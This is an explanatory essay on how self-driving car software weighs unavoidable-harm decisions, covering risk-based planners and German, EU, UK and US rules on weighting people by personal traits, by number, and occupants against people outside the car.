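# Fixed priority rules for unavoidable harm in self-driving cars

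## What an unavoidable-harm decision is and how a self-driving car makes one

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, too close for the car to stop in time. The car can brake in its lane, towards the pedestrian, or brake and swerve towards a cyclist in the next lane. This is an unavoidable-harm decision, which is a choice between manoeuvres when every available one puts someone or something at serious risk.

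Some laws and ethics codes contain priority rules, which set in advance how the software may choose by ranking harms or forbidding certain grounds for ranking them. The best-known rule, from Germany, puts human life first and forbids the software to weight people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. How far such a rule can constrain what a car does depends a good deal on what the software computes in the last seconds before a crash.

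### The last seconds

Engineers have traditionally split driving software into four subsystems, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception comes first and merges the partial pictures from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the American robotaxi operator Waymo's account of its own system, says that a neural network combines their signals over time and outputs objects and their meaning. In the example, the objects would be a pedestrian, a cyclist and two vans.

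The software then estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Because these positions are uncertain, it estimates a range of possibilities. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a research planner with public code that does this. A neural network predicts the most likely path for each road user, surrounded by a two-dimensional bell curve of less likely positions. The planner uses that curve and the shapes of the objects to calculate the probability of a collision at every position the car might occupy.

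The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then generates many candidate paths, such as braking hard in a straight line, braking while drifting half a metre left, or braking less and swerving fully. Geisslinger and colleagues sort the candidates into four levels of validity. The planner may take a path that exceeds a set maximum of acceptable risk only if every better level is empty. It scores each path in the best level that still has candidates and takes the one with the best score. The control software turns that path into steering and brake commands.

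The car then repeats the cycle with new sensor data. The "decision" is therefore a series of small decisions, and if the pedestrian jumps back, the car can abandon the swerve in the next cycle.

Commercial systems partly merge these stages. Waymo uses one decoder network to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer then verifies the paths. But the software still has to work out the same things in roughly the same order.

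### Risk in place of certain death

A planner like the Munich one compares risks, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it, or R = p × H. Geisslinger and colleagues express harm on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). They estimate it from the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between them and the area of impact, using a statistical model they fitted to American crash records. The model treats people inside and outside vehicles separately, and leaves out age and gender. Since p and H both change along a path, the path's risk for a given person is the highest value of p × H along it.

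The numbers in this example are invented. Braking in the lane leaves a 60% chance of hitting the pedestrian at low speed, with a harm of 0.2, so the pedestrian's risk is 0.12. Swerving avoids the pedestrian but creates a 20% chance of hitting the cyclist. That collision would be faster, because tyres have less grip for braking while they are turning the car, so the harm is 0.5 and the cyclist's risk is 0.10. A planner that adds up risk and counts both people equally will swerve, because the total risk is slightly lower.

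This differs from the trolley problem, where most public discussion of the subject starts. In that thought experiment, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, software replaces the bystander. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) collects the standard objections to applying the thought experiment to cars: it offers two options where a road usually offers more, fixes the outcomes beforehand, and assumes perfect knowledge of the surroundings. A car might instead estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Whether it should change lanes then depends on a calculation from these uncertain estimates, in which no one's death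 is certain.

The extra options matter as much as the uncertainty. In one popular version of the dilemma, a car entering a tunnel must hit either a child or the wall. Goodall points out that the car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, in the hope that the child moves enough to survive. This would divide the risk between the child and the passenger, which is not an option in the trolley problem.

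The European Commission's expert group on driverless mobility built its advice on the same idea. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) concede in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They would accept the behaviour as ethical if it "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk", in pursuit of safer roads and equality between categories of road user. On this view, the car needs no separate ethics module for crashes, because the principles that govern its ordinary driving also apply in a crash.

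Multiplying probability by harm still leaves moral questions unresolved. Under the formula, ten people who each face a 10% chance of death count the same as one person who faces certain death, but many people would not treat them as equal. Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise more than proportionally as death becomes more likely. He also defends trolley cases as a quick test of a proposed strategy. For example, a car that always maximises overall safety and must hit one of two motorcyclists will always pick the one wearing a helmet, which is a good reason to reconsider the strategy. Trolley cases are useful for this kind of test, even though they don't describe what the planner sees.

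### Risk in ordinary driving

If dilemmas are the extreme end of a continuous distribution of risk, less extreme driving decisions deserve attention too. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road, each extra ten centimetres of room for the cyclist brings the car ten centimetres closer to oncoming traffic. Any one pass is unlikely to hurt anyone, but over millions of passes some people will be hurt, and the chosen gap affects who they are. Goodall similarly argues that once software sets the car's position in its lane, its distance from vehicles ahead and the buffer it leaves a pedestrian, an imbalance in risk becomes a corresponding imbalance in crashes.

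His clearest example comes from a 2014 patent. A self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves away from the lorry and closer to the small car to keep overall risk down, presumably because a collision with the small car would be less severe. Across a fleet, this shifts some risk from lorry drivers to the drivers of small cars, none of whom agreed to it. If small cars are cheaper, it also shifts risk towards people with lower incomes.

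A second patent, awarded to Google in 2015, expresses such trade-offs as numbers. In its example, a car has stopped behind a lorry that hides the traffic light, and it could move left for a better view. The patent assigns each bad event a magnitude and a probability and multiplies them. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the information from the camera's current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1. Goodall notes that the figures are only illustrations, and putting both events on one scale is not sinister. But someone has to choose the magnitude for hitting a pedestrian, and that choice affects how the car drives even when nothing goes wrong.

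A planner can also rule out a maneuver that is too risky. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built keeps the car behind a group of cyclists when overtaking them would exceed the maximum acceptable risk. This protects the cyclists but delays the passengers.

It also matters whose risk the car counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from different road users' perspectives, on the grounds that the existing planning literature pays little attention to the difference. A car that minimises only its own occupants' risk and a car that minimises everybody's can both be called "risk-minimising", but only the second takes into account the risk to a cyclist in front of it.

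### Two kinds of planner

In the first kind of planner, engineers write a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path, and the planner takes the path with the lowest score. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists travel distance, comfort, energy use and the probability of a collision as typical terms. Geisslinger and colleagues add up costs for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but when no path within the risk limit remains, they score paths on risk alone. The main advantage of this design is that people can read the formula. After a crash, an investigator can use the calculation to trace why the planner chose one path over another, and if the public dislikes the weight given to a term, an engineer can change it.

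A learned planner chooses actions with a neural network trained on driving data or by trial and error. The network's behavior around cyclists comes from its training examples and rewards, not from a value that someone assigned to a cyclist's risk, and it may include habits that the developers never intended. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several known shortcuts, including copying the expert driver's previous action instead of responding to the scene.

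Many systems mix the two. Waymo's driver is learned, trained partly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards, in simulation), but the company argues against using a single network to turn raw pixels into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such "end-to-end" systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's own safeguard, a validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law and acts as a backstop if a path risks a collision. When every path risks a collision, rejecting risky paths is not enough, and the system also needs a way to rank them. Neither source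 sets out such a ranking.

Any planner that produces a path still ranks people's risks in some way. Its effective weight is how heavily its behaviour counts one person's risk relative to another's, whatever its code or documents specify. In the invented example, the pedestrian's risk was 0.12 and the cyclist's 0.10. A planner that counts both equally swerves, while one that counts the cyclist's risk more than 1.2 times as heavily as the pedestrian's brakes in its lane. An observer could work out the weight without seeing the code by replaying the scene with slightly different speeds and distances and noting where the car switches manoeuvres. This would check whether a written cost function does what its designers meant. A learned planner may have no formula to read, so its behaviour is the main evidence of how it weighs risks.

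### How often such decisions arise

Many people in the industry regard unavoidable-harm decisions as a distraction. David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth in August 2026. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his view that, in theory, a self-driving car could never end up unable to prevent an accident. The French car magazine added "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) called the necessary combination of circumstances "vanishingly unlikely" and said that such collisions never appear in the news or in judicial decisions. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that manufacturers tend to say they are programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems.

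Twohig's claim is too strong if it means that a self-driving car can always stop. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the American federal crash investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child came out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Even a very fast reaction once the child was in view did not prevent the collision. Waymo describes hard braking, however, so the case is not an example of a car choosing between two people.

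A better version of Twohig's argument is that a careful enough car would never have got that close. The safety engineer Phil Koopman uses this version against the companies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that a child emerging between double-parked cars at school drop-off time is foreseeable, and that a careful human driver would have adjusted to the setting before any child was visible. The federal road safety regulator has opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution. If Koopman is right, a crash is only ever unavoidable from some moment on, and the car's choices before that moment are part of how it ordinarily distributes risk. True dilemmas would then be rarer, and the weights the car uses in everyday driving would matter more.

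The other reply to the industry view is that even rare situations add up over enough miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up about 27 times. At the same rate, it would come up 320,000 times a year across all United States traffic, which covers roughly 3.2 trillion vehicle miles annually. The once-in-ten-million rate is only an illustration, since no one seems to have measured the real one, but Waymo writes of the "one in a million events" that its cars handle every week.

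The crash record shows that these events currently rarely end in injury. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 95% fewer, or about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Regardless of fault, Waymo's cars have had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, against an expected 65. Waymo takes the figures for its own cars from crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check.

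These figures support much of the sceptics' case, but they don't show how many crashes involved dilemmas. They sort crashes by type and severity, not by whether a swerve would have endangered someone else. The 16 injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are also far too few to show whether a planner gives one group's risk less weight than another's.

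## What the existing rules require

German law limits in advance how self-driving cars may weigh one harm against another, regardless of later crash data. An ethics commission wrote a non-binding code in 2017, parliament put part of it into the Road Traffic Act in 2021, and the transport ministry added technical requirements by ordinance in 2022. The three texts differ, although people often describe them as one rule. For example, the Act does not include the code's best-known ban, on sacrificing one life to save several.

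### The 2017 ethics code

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission that produced *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The report sets out twenty rules, many of them about matters such as data, driver training and the handover between driver and car. Rule 5 directs engineers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover dilemmas that arise anyway, and rule 18 covers machine learning.

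Rule 7 puts human life first. It requires engineers, as far as the technology allows, to program the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that damage to property could also end up hurting many people, and its report gives the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a metropolitan power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could build it and it would work in most cases, while no car could yet follow a more refined rule. When injury to people is ruled out, the report ranks highly developed animals above ordinary property.

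Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission believes nobody can standardise these decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend on the particular situation and on how the people in it happen to behave. The report gives the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff at the side. A human driver could choose to risk his own life, but a programmer would be deciding for someone else, in advance, in general terms and without seeing the road.

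The commission also drew on criminal law. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find him not culpable. The court makes that judgment afterwards, based on the special circumstances of the case, and the commission did not think engineers could readily turn such judgments into code.

Even under rule 8, a car in a dilemma will take some path, and rule 9 limits the grounds for choosing it. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting lives against one another, for example by endangering one person to save several, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Those who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who do not.

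The ban on offsetting is in tension with the permission to reduce injuries. The commission distinguishes the two by timing. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, and programming that keeps their number low could be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. In an actual emergency, the commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. But a planner uses the same code for both. Engineers write the instruction in advance, for people nobody can identify, and the car then applies it to the people in front of it.

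The report also allows for an exception. If several lives are already under immediate threat, and the only question is how many innocent people the car can save, the commission thought it reasonable to require the action that kills the fewest. The clearest case is a car that cannot avoid a group of three people but can steer to hit only one of them. The members could not agree on how widely the exception applies and recommended further study. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds the commission's explanation confused, and it is hard to disagree. Suppose that two pedestrians step out together and the car could swerve towards one cyclist. The pedestrians are already under threat and the cyclist is not, so the ban on offsetting seems to rule out swerving just because it would hit fewer people. But a lawyer could also describe all three as at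 risk from the same out-of-control car, and then the exception might apply.

The protection of uninvolved people has a similar problem, because the commission did not define "uninvolved." A passenger has chosen to ride in the car, unlike someone sitting outside a café. A cyclist in the next lane is harder to classify, because she takes part in traffic but creates much less of its danger. The commission adds that nobody may require car users to give up their lives for others, so protecting car users does not automatically come second.

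Under rule 18, companies may use systems that learn during operation if these make driving safer, but may not deploy self-learning systems that undermine the rest of the code. The commission seems to have had in mind a car that keeps learning on the road. A company that trains a planner and freezes it before release could argue that its car is not "self-learning", which would make the rule fairly easy to escape. A more sensible reading is that the finished system must respect the other rules, wherever its behaviour came from.

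### The Road Traffic Act

The binding rule is in section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended on 12 May 2026. The section applies to cars that drive without a driver in an approved operating area. Section 1a, on automated cars in which a driver must stay ready to take over, has no comparable requirement. The rule therefore does not cover a private car that drives itself on the motorway while its owner reads, if the owner must still take the wheel when asked.

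Under section 1e(2) no. 2, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- **Letter a:** its design aims at avoiding and reducing harm.
- **Letter b:** if the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system takes their importance into account and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
- **Letter c:** if the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics.

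The three conditions are worded exactly as in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that the federal government sent to parliament with an explanatory memorandum. German courts often consult such memoranda when a statute is unclear.

The government wanted to implement the ethics commission's findings within the limits of the constitution, particularly the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law and the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2. Because any list of individual dilemmas would have gaps, it chose a general rule that would set a framework for "programming parameters". It also left the final decision to the car. A human supervisor can propose manoeuvres from a control centre, but the car must not carry out any that would endanger people, a duty the memorandum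 ties to letters a to c. The car alone must handle sudden problems in steering and braking.

Letter b gives life the "highest priority" but does not rank the other interests below it. A broken leg clearly matters more than a broken fence, but that ranking has to come from rule 7 or the constitution. Probability is a harder problem. Suppose that one manoeuvre carries a 50% chance of breaking a pedestrian's leg, and the other a one-in-100,000 chance of killing an oncoming driver. If life has strict priority, the car must accept the 50% risk of breaking the leg to avoid the tiny risk of a death. Applied consistently, that reading would leave the planner unable to act, because almost every manoeuvre carries some small risk of death. It makes more sense to read letter b as giving life the greatest weight in a calculation that also includes probabilities, and the 2022 ordinance supports this reading.

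### Letter c, word by word

Letter c applies when human life is endangered ("Gefährdung von Menschenleben"), even if nobody dies. It does not expressly cover a case where the car must break either one person's wrist or another's and neither person's life is in danger. A manufacturer could therefore argue that in a low-speed collision it may let the car favour the younger person. The code had no such gap, since rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents in general.

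The argument is probably weak in practice. Almost any collision between a car and an unprotected person carries some danger to life, and the memorandum cites the right to physical integrity as well as the right to life. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) also point out that lawyers have to read the Act together with other law, including discrimination law. Lütge was a member of the ethics commission. Still, a court would have to close the gap by interpretation.

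The Act does not define "personal characteristics" either. The memorandum gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples and introduces them with "etwa" ("for instance"), so the list is open. Ethnicity or disability would surely belong on it. Kriebitz and colleagues raise the harder case of a car that must hit either a pedestrian who crossed on red or one who crossed on green. They consider it questionable whether obedience to the law is a personal characteristic, and the Act doesn't settle it. Crossing on red is conduct rather than a trait, which counts against including it. Goodall's motorcyclist with a helmet is a similar case, since a helmet is neither a bodily trait nor quite a form of conduct.

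The word "weighting" ("Gewichtung") is also ambiguous. Suppose a planner assigns equal value to all lives but correctly predicts that an impact a thirty-year-old would survive would kill an eighty-year-old. It will tend to steer away from the older person. Its designers could reply that they weighted nobody and only estimated the harm accurately. But the car's choice would still depend on age, and letter c bans weighting on the basis of ("anhand") personal characteristics. A cautious manufacturer would leave age out of the harm estimate as well, which would make the car's predictions of who will die less accurate.

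The system may not "provide for" such weighting, and the German verb, "vorsieht", ordinarily suggests a plan. A system plainly provides for it if engineers write a lower value for older pedestrians into the cost function. It is much less clear whether a learned planner does so when its neural network picks up the same tendency from training data without anyone intending or noticing it.

A manufacturer could defend the narrow reading by citing the memorandum, which refers to parameters and to procedures that someone programs beforehand. This wording suggests an engineer making a choice, and the memorandum does not mention weights learned in training. The government ran its standard gender-equality check on the bill and concluded that the law offered no basis for hidden disadvantages, but the check did not cover any car's software.

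The grammar supports the broad reading. The subject of "vorsieht" is the accident-avoidance system, not its manufacturer, and the clause doesn't require intent. The broad reading also fits section 1e, which lists what the equipment must be able to do. A manufacturer who declares that a car meets those conditions is making a statement about the car, and good intentions would not make that statement true. Rule 18 of the code also supports this reading. The narrow reading would have the odd result that a company could avoid the ban by letting a network learn behavior that its engineers may not program explicitly.

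The broad reading therefore seems better, at least where the difference in treatment is stable and large enough for a manufacturer to find. It is less convincing for a small statistical difference that shows up only after millions of simulated crashes, because saying the system "provides for" such a difference goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

Kirchmair notes that the Act bans the use of personal characteristics but contains neither a general ban on offsetting, meaning counting victims against one another, nor a duty to save the greater number. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so letter c does not prohibit offsetting. The duty to reduce harm in letter a could even support a planner that chooses to hit one person instead of three.

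However, most German legal scholars read the guarantee of human dignity as a strict prohibition on offsetting, and no ordinary statute can override the constitution. The memorandum also requires anyone balancing legal interests to consider the points the ethics commission raised. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the Act follows the commission on this, but they want a clear statement because developers need one. Until parliament provides it, manufacturers take a legal risk whether or not they program their cars to weigh the number of people at risk.

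### The 2022 ordinance and the occupant rule

Germany's transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, turned the Act into technical requirements in its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV. Section 3(8) describes a sequence close to the one a planner already follows. The car must first detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects. It must then carry out a "Risikoabwägung", a weighing of risks, that covers every legal interest at stake and follows letters a to c, and predict how everything around it will move. Lastly, it must carry out a manoeuvre that suits the result, such as braking or swerving.

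The ordinance requires the car to assume in its prediction that moving vehicles can brake at no more than ten metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in about ten metres.

This sequence shows that the ministry expected cars to compare risks, not certain deaths. But the ordinance gives no weights for comparing them, such as a figure for how a 10% chance of killing one person compares with a 40% chance of injuring another. This is Kirchmair's main technical complaint. He argues that human drivers can work with general rules but software needs numbers, and that carmakers choose those numbers as long as the law provides none.

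Annex 1 adds a more general requirement that the car, when driving, give the highest priority to the safety of all road users, uninvolved third parties and occupants. "Safety" is wider than "life", so this helps fill the gap on non-fatal injuries. The requirement puts safety above punctuality or comfort, but it doesn't rank one person's safety against another's.

Under No. 1.1 of the annex, the car must avoid collisions with other people if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. If it can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not treat protecting the people outside as secondary. Kirchmair calls this occupant rule the "Mercedes rule" and traces it to a Mercedes representative's remark, reported in October 2016, that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead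 of, for example, pedestrians'. The ministry issued the ordinance nearly six years later, and the ordinance does not mention the remark, so the link rests on Kirchmair's account.

In an example with invented numbers, a car can either hit a pedestrian, with a risk of 0.12 to the pedestrian, or steer into a wall, with a risk of 0.10 to its only passenger. Both collisions could be fatal. A planner that counts both people equally steers into the wall. A planner that counts the passenger 1.5 times as heavily raises the passenger's weighted risk to 0.15 and hits the pedestrian, which the occupant rule forbids. A planner that counts the pedestrian 1.5 times as heavily complies, because the rule only requires that people outside the car have at least as much effective weight as the occupants.

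The ethics commission's view that car users owe nobody their lives is a reason not to give people outside the car much more weight than its occupants. Only equal weights fit both texts comfortably. But the occupant rule doesn't settle what happens when there are several passengers. If a driverless shuttle carries six people and a pedestrian stands in its path, equal weight per person protects the passengers in most cases because there are more of them. Whether that makes the pedestrian "secondary" depends on whether the car may count people at all, which parliament left open.

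The conflict also arises in a more everyday form in shuttles. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the annex limits acceleration in normal operation to 2.4 metres per second squared. If that limit also covers braking, as its purpose suggests, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop. A hard emergency stop at eight metres per second squared would take only 4.3 metres, but passengers might fall. The annex allows the shuttle to exceed the limit depending on verifiable factors that affect the danger to occupants and to people outside. The manufacturer must therefore decide how likely a collision has to be before the shuttle brakes hard enough to risk passengers falling. The occupant rule helps with that decision only if lives are in danger both inside and outside the shuttle.

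These provisions have rarely been applied so far. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the step from testing to regular operation had stalled in Germany while other countries moved faster. Section 16(5) of the ordinance lets the federal motor transport authority exempt test vehicles from all of section 1e, including letter c. The operator must still submit a development plan that takes section 1e(2) into account, but the ban on weighting by age or sex binds a commercial robotaxi more firmly than the prototype used to develop its planner.

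### Other jurisdictions

The table compares the German texts with rules elsewhere. "No rule" means that a text has no express provision on the point, though other law may still apply.

| Text | Personal characteristics | Number of people | Occupants and people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code, 2017 (not binding) | Bans any distinction | Bans offsetting, with a disputed exception | Bans sacrificing uninvolved people |
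| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Bans weighting when lives are in danger | No rule | No rule |
| German ordinance, 2022 | Applies the Act's ban | No rule | People outside may not rank below occupants |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted | Bans weighting when lives are at risk | No rule | People outside may not rank below occupants |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
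| US federal and state law, as of 2023 | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The German rule has spread to EU law through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless systems. Annex II, which Kirchmair quotes, forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and it also contains an occupant rule. Like the German Act, it uses the verb "provide for", which raises the same doubt about weights that nobody wrote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since changed the regulation, at least in other respects. An EU approval can now replace the German operating licence, but a car in Germany must still meet the conditions of section 1e(2), including letters a to c.

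Under an EU provision with no counterpart in letters a to c, the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are. This is compatible with the ban on personal characteristics if vulnerability refers to the way someone is travelling. A planner may then give extra care to a cyclist because she has no vehicle body around her, but not because of her age. If vulnerability included age, the provision would conflict with the ban, since an eighty-year-old is more vulnerable than a thirty-year-old. The text doesn't spell out this distinction, which is hard to apply to children because a careful driver slows down near them on account of their age.

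The EU text is no clearer than the German one on whether a car must steer towards a smaller group to spare a larger one. It requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, and Kirchmair observes that this may or may not include such steering. The European Commission's expert group left the same question open in 2020 and recommended involving the public.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act has no clause on how a car should weigh one person against another. A fleet could therefore be much safer than the average human driver while its remaining risk fell more heavily on one group, and the safety standard alone would not prohibit this.

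The same is true of the test that Bitkom expects from a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which was still in preparation in February 2026. Bitkom describes the test as the absence of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users, meaning that the risk left after all precautions must stay below a set threshold. It wants Germany to replace a stricter clause in the ordinance with this test. Under that clause, the authority may license a car only if its operation endangers nobody's life or health. Bitkom has a fair point, because no car on a public road can meet that clause literally. But a threshold for acceptable risk can't replace a ban on unequal weighting, because they serve different purposes.

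When Kirchmair surveyed US law in 2023, he found no federal or state rule on such dilemmas. Arizona, one of the more permissive states, required driverless cars to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system failed. That requirement covers how a car should stop safely when it can't continue its trip, but not how it should choose between two people in its path. Kirchmair doubted that manufacturers would fill the gap on their own, since any rule they published would describe whom their cars might hit.

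## Arguments for and against ignoring age, sex and number

German law bans a driverless car from weighting people by age or sex, but it has no express rule on whether the car may count them. Debates about "weighing lives" often treat these as one question, but a planner could count the people in its path and ignore everything else about them. The argument from human dignity, which is the main reason for the German rules, is much stronger against considering traits than against considering numbers.

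### The argument from dignity

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Every human life has equal worth.
2. A rule that ranks people by a trait, when their lives are at stake, treats some lives as worth less.
3. Nobody may write a rule that treats some lives as worth less.
4. So no trait may decide whom a car hits.

In Germany, the equal worth of lives is settled constitutional law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, on a statute about hijacked aircraft, holds that all human lives are equally valuable and that people have dignity whatever their characteristics, physical or mental state, accomplishments or social status.

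Constitutional rights primarily bind the state, so they may not directly bind carmakers, which are private companies. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a professor of public law at Trier, replies in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?", 2019) that dignity also has effects between private parties, so a company would act unlawfully if it programmed a car to prefer the young. Her argument has mattered less since 2021, when Germany's Road Traffic Act itself banned such programming.

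Most of the dispute is about the claim that ranking by a trait treats some lives as worth less. Many rules mention a trait without demeaning anyone. As von Ungern-Sternberg points out, voting rights and life insurance premiums both depend on age, but they reflect maturity and the likelihood of a claim, not the value of anyone's life. A defender of sparing children could similarly argue that the car is preventing a bigger loss, not valuing the child more. Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects rules that make the strength of a person's right to life depend on their remaining years. She accepts age and sex as inputs for predicting how badly a crash would injure someone, which goes further than a cautious reading of the Act would allow.

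### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man took over a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without harming anyone. The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 in response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if that was the only way to stop someone who intended to use it to kill people.

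Six people who flew often challenged the provision and won on two grounds, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). First, the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. Second, the provision violated the right to life together with human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane can neither escape nor influence what happens to them. The court reasoned that if the state kills them to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means and treats them as "mere objects".

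The court considered several ways round this conclusion and rejected them:

- **Passengers accept the risk when they board.** The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They will die anyway.** Life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left, and officials on the ground can rarely be sure that rescue is impossible.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

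The court did not object on dignity grounds to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. Its reasoning did not depend on how many attackers there were.

The Ethics Commission took from the judgment the principle that nobody may sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. It acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this principle, but thought lawmakers should follow it. For self-driving cars, the judgment is most directly relevant to numbers, because it covered cases such as a plane with a few dozen passengers heading for a full stadium. It did not rule on traits such as age and sex, but its reasoning about them is clear.

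It is less clear how far any of this applies to roads. A missile kills almost everyone on board, whereas a swerve usually changes several people's chances of injury. Kirchmair therefore considers the hijacking a misleading model for crashes, and he seems right about most of them. The analogy is closer when a car would have to mount a pavement at speed and hit someone standing a few metres away.

### Whether numbers may count

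Despite its ban on offsetting, the Commission was open to general programming that reduces casualties. It reasoned that a program that lowers everyone's risk equally, before anyone knows who will be hit, is in the interest even of the person it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but is still in each person's interest. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue similarly that a moral rule must serve everyone's interests, as judged in advance, and that a rule that reduces deaths does so.

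An invented example shows how much depends on the word "equally". Suppose 100 cars each face a group of three pedestrians and one person alone, and anyone a car hits will die. The group is in the car's lane in half the cases, and the single person is in the rest.

| | Cars stay in lane | Cars hit the fewest people |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 200 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Risk if you don't know where you will be | 50% | 25% |
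| Risk if you always walk in a group | 50% | 0% |
| Risk if you always walk alone | 50% | 100% |

Someone who could end up in any position, alone or in a group, should prefer the cars that hit the fewest people, but someone who always walks alone should not. The Commission's condition that risk must fall "in equal measure" would therefore rule out this program, and probably most realistic ones. If children go to school in groups and pensioners shop by themselves, a planner that counts people will also tend to favour children, even without data on anyone's age.

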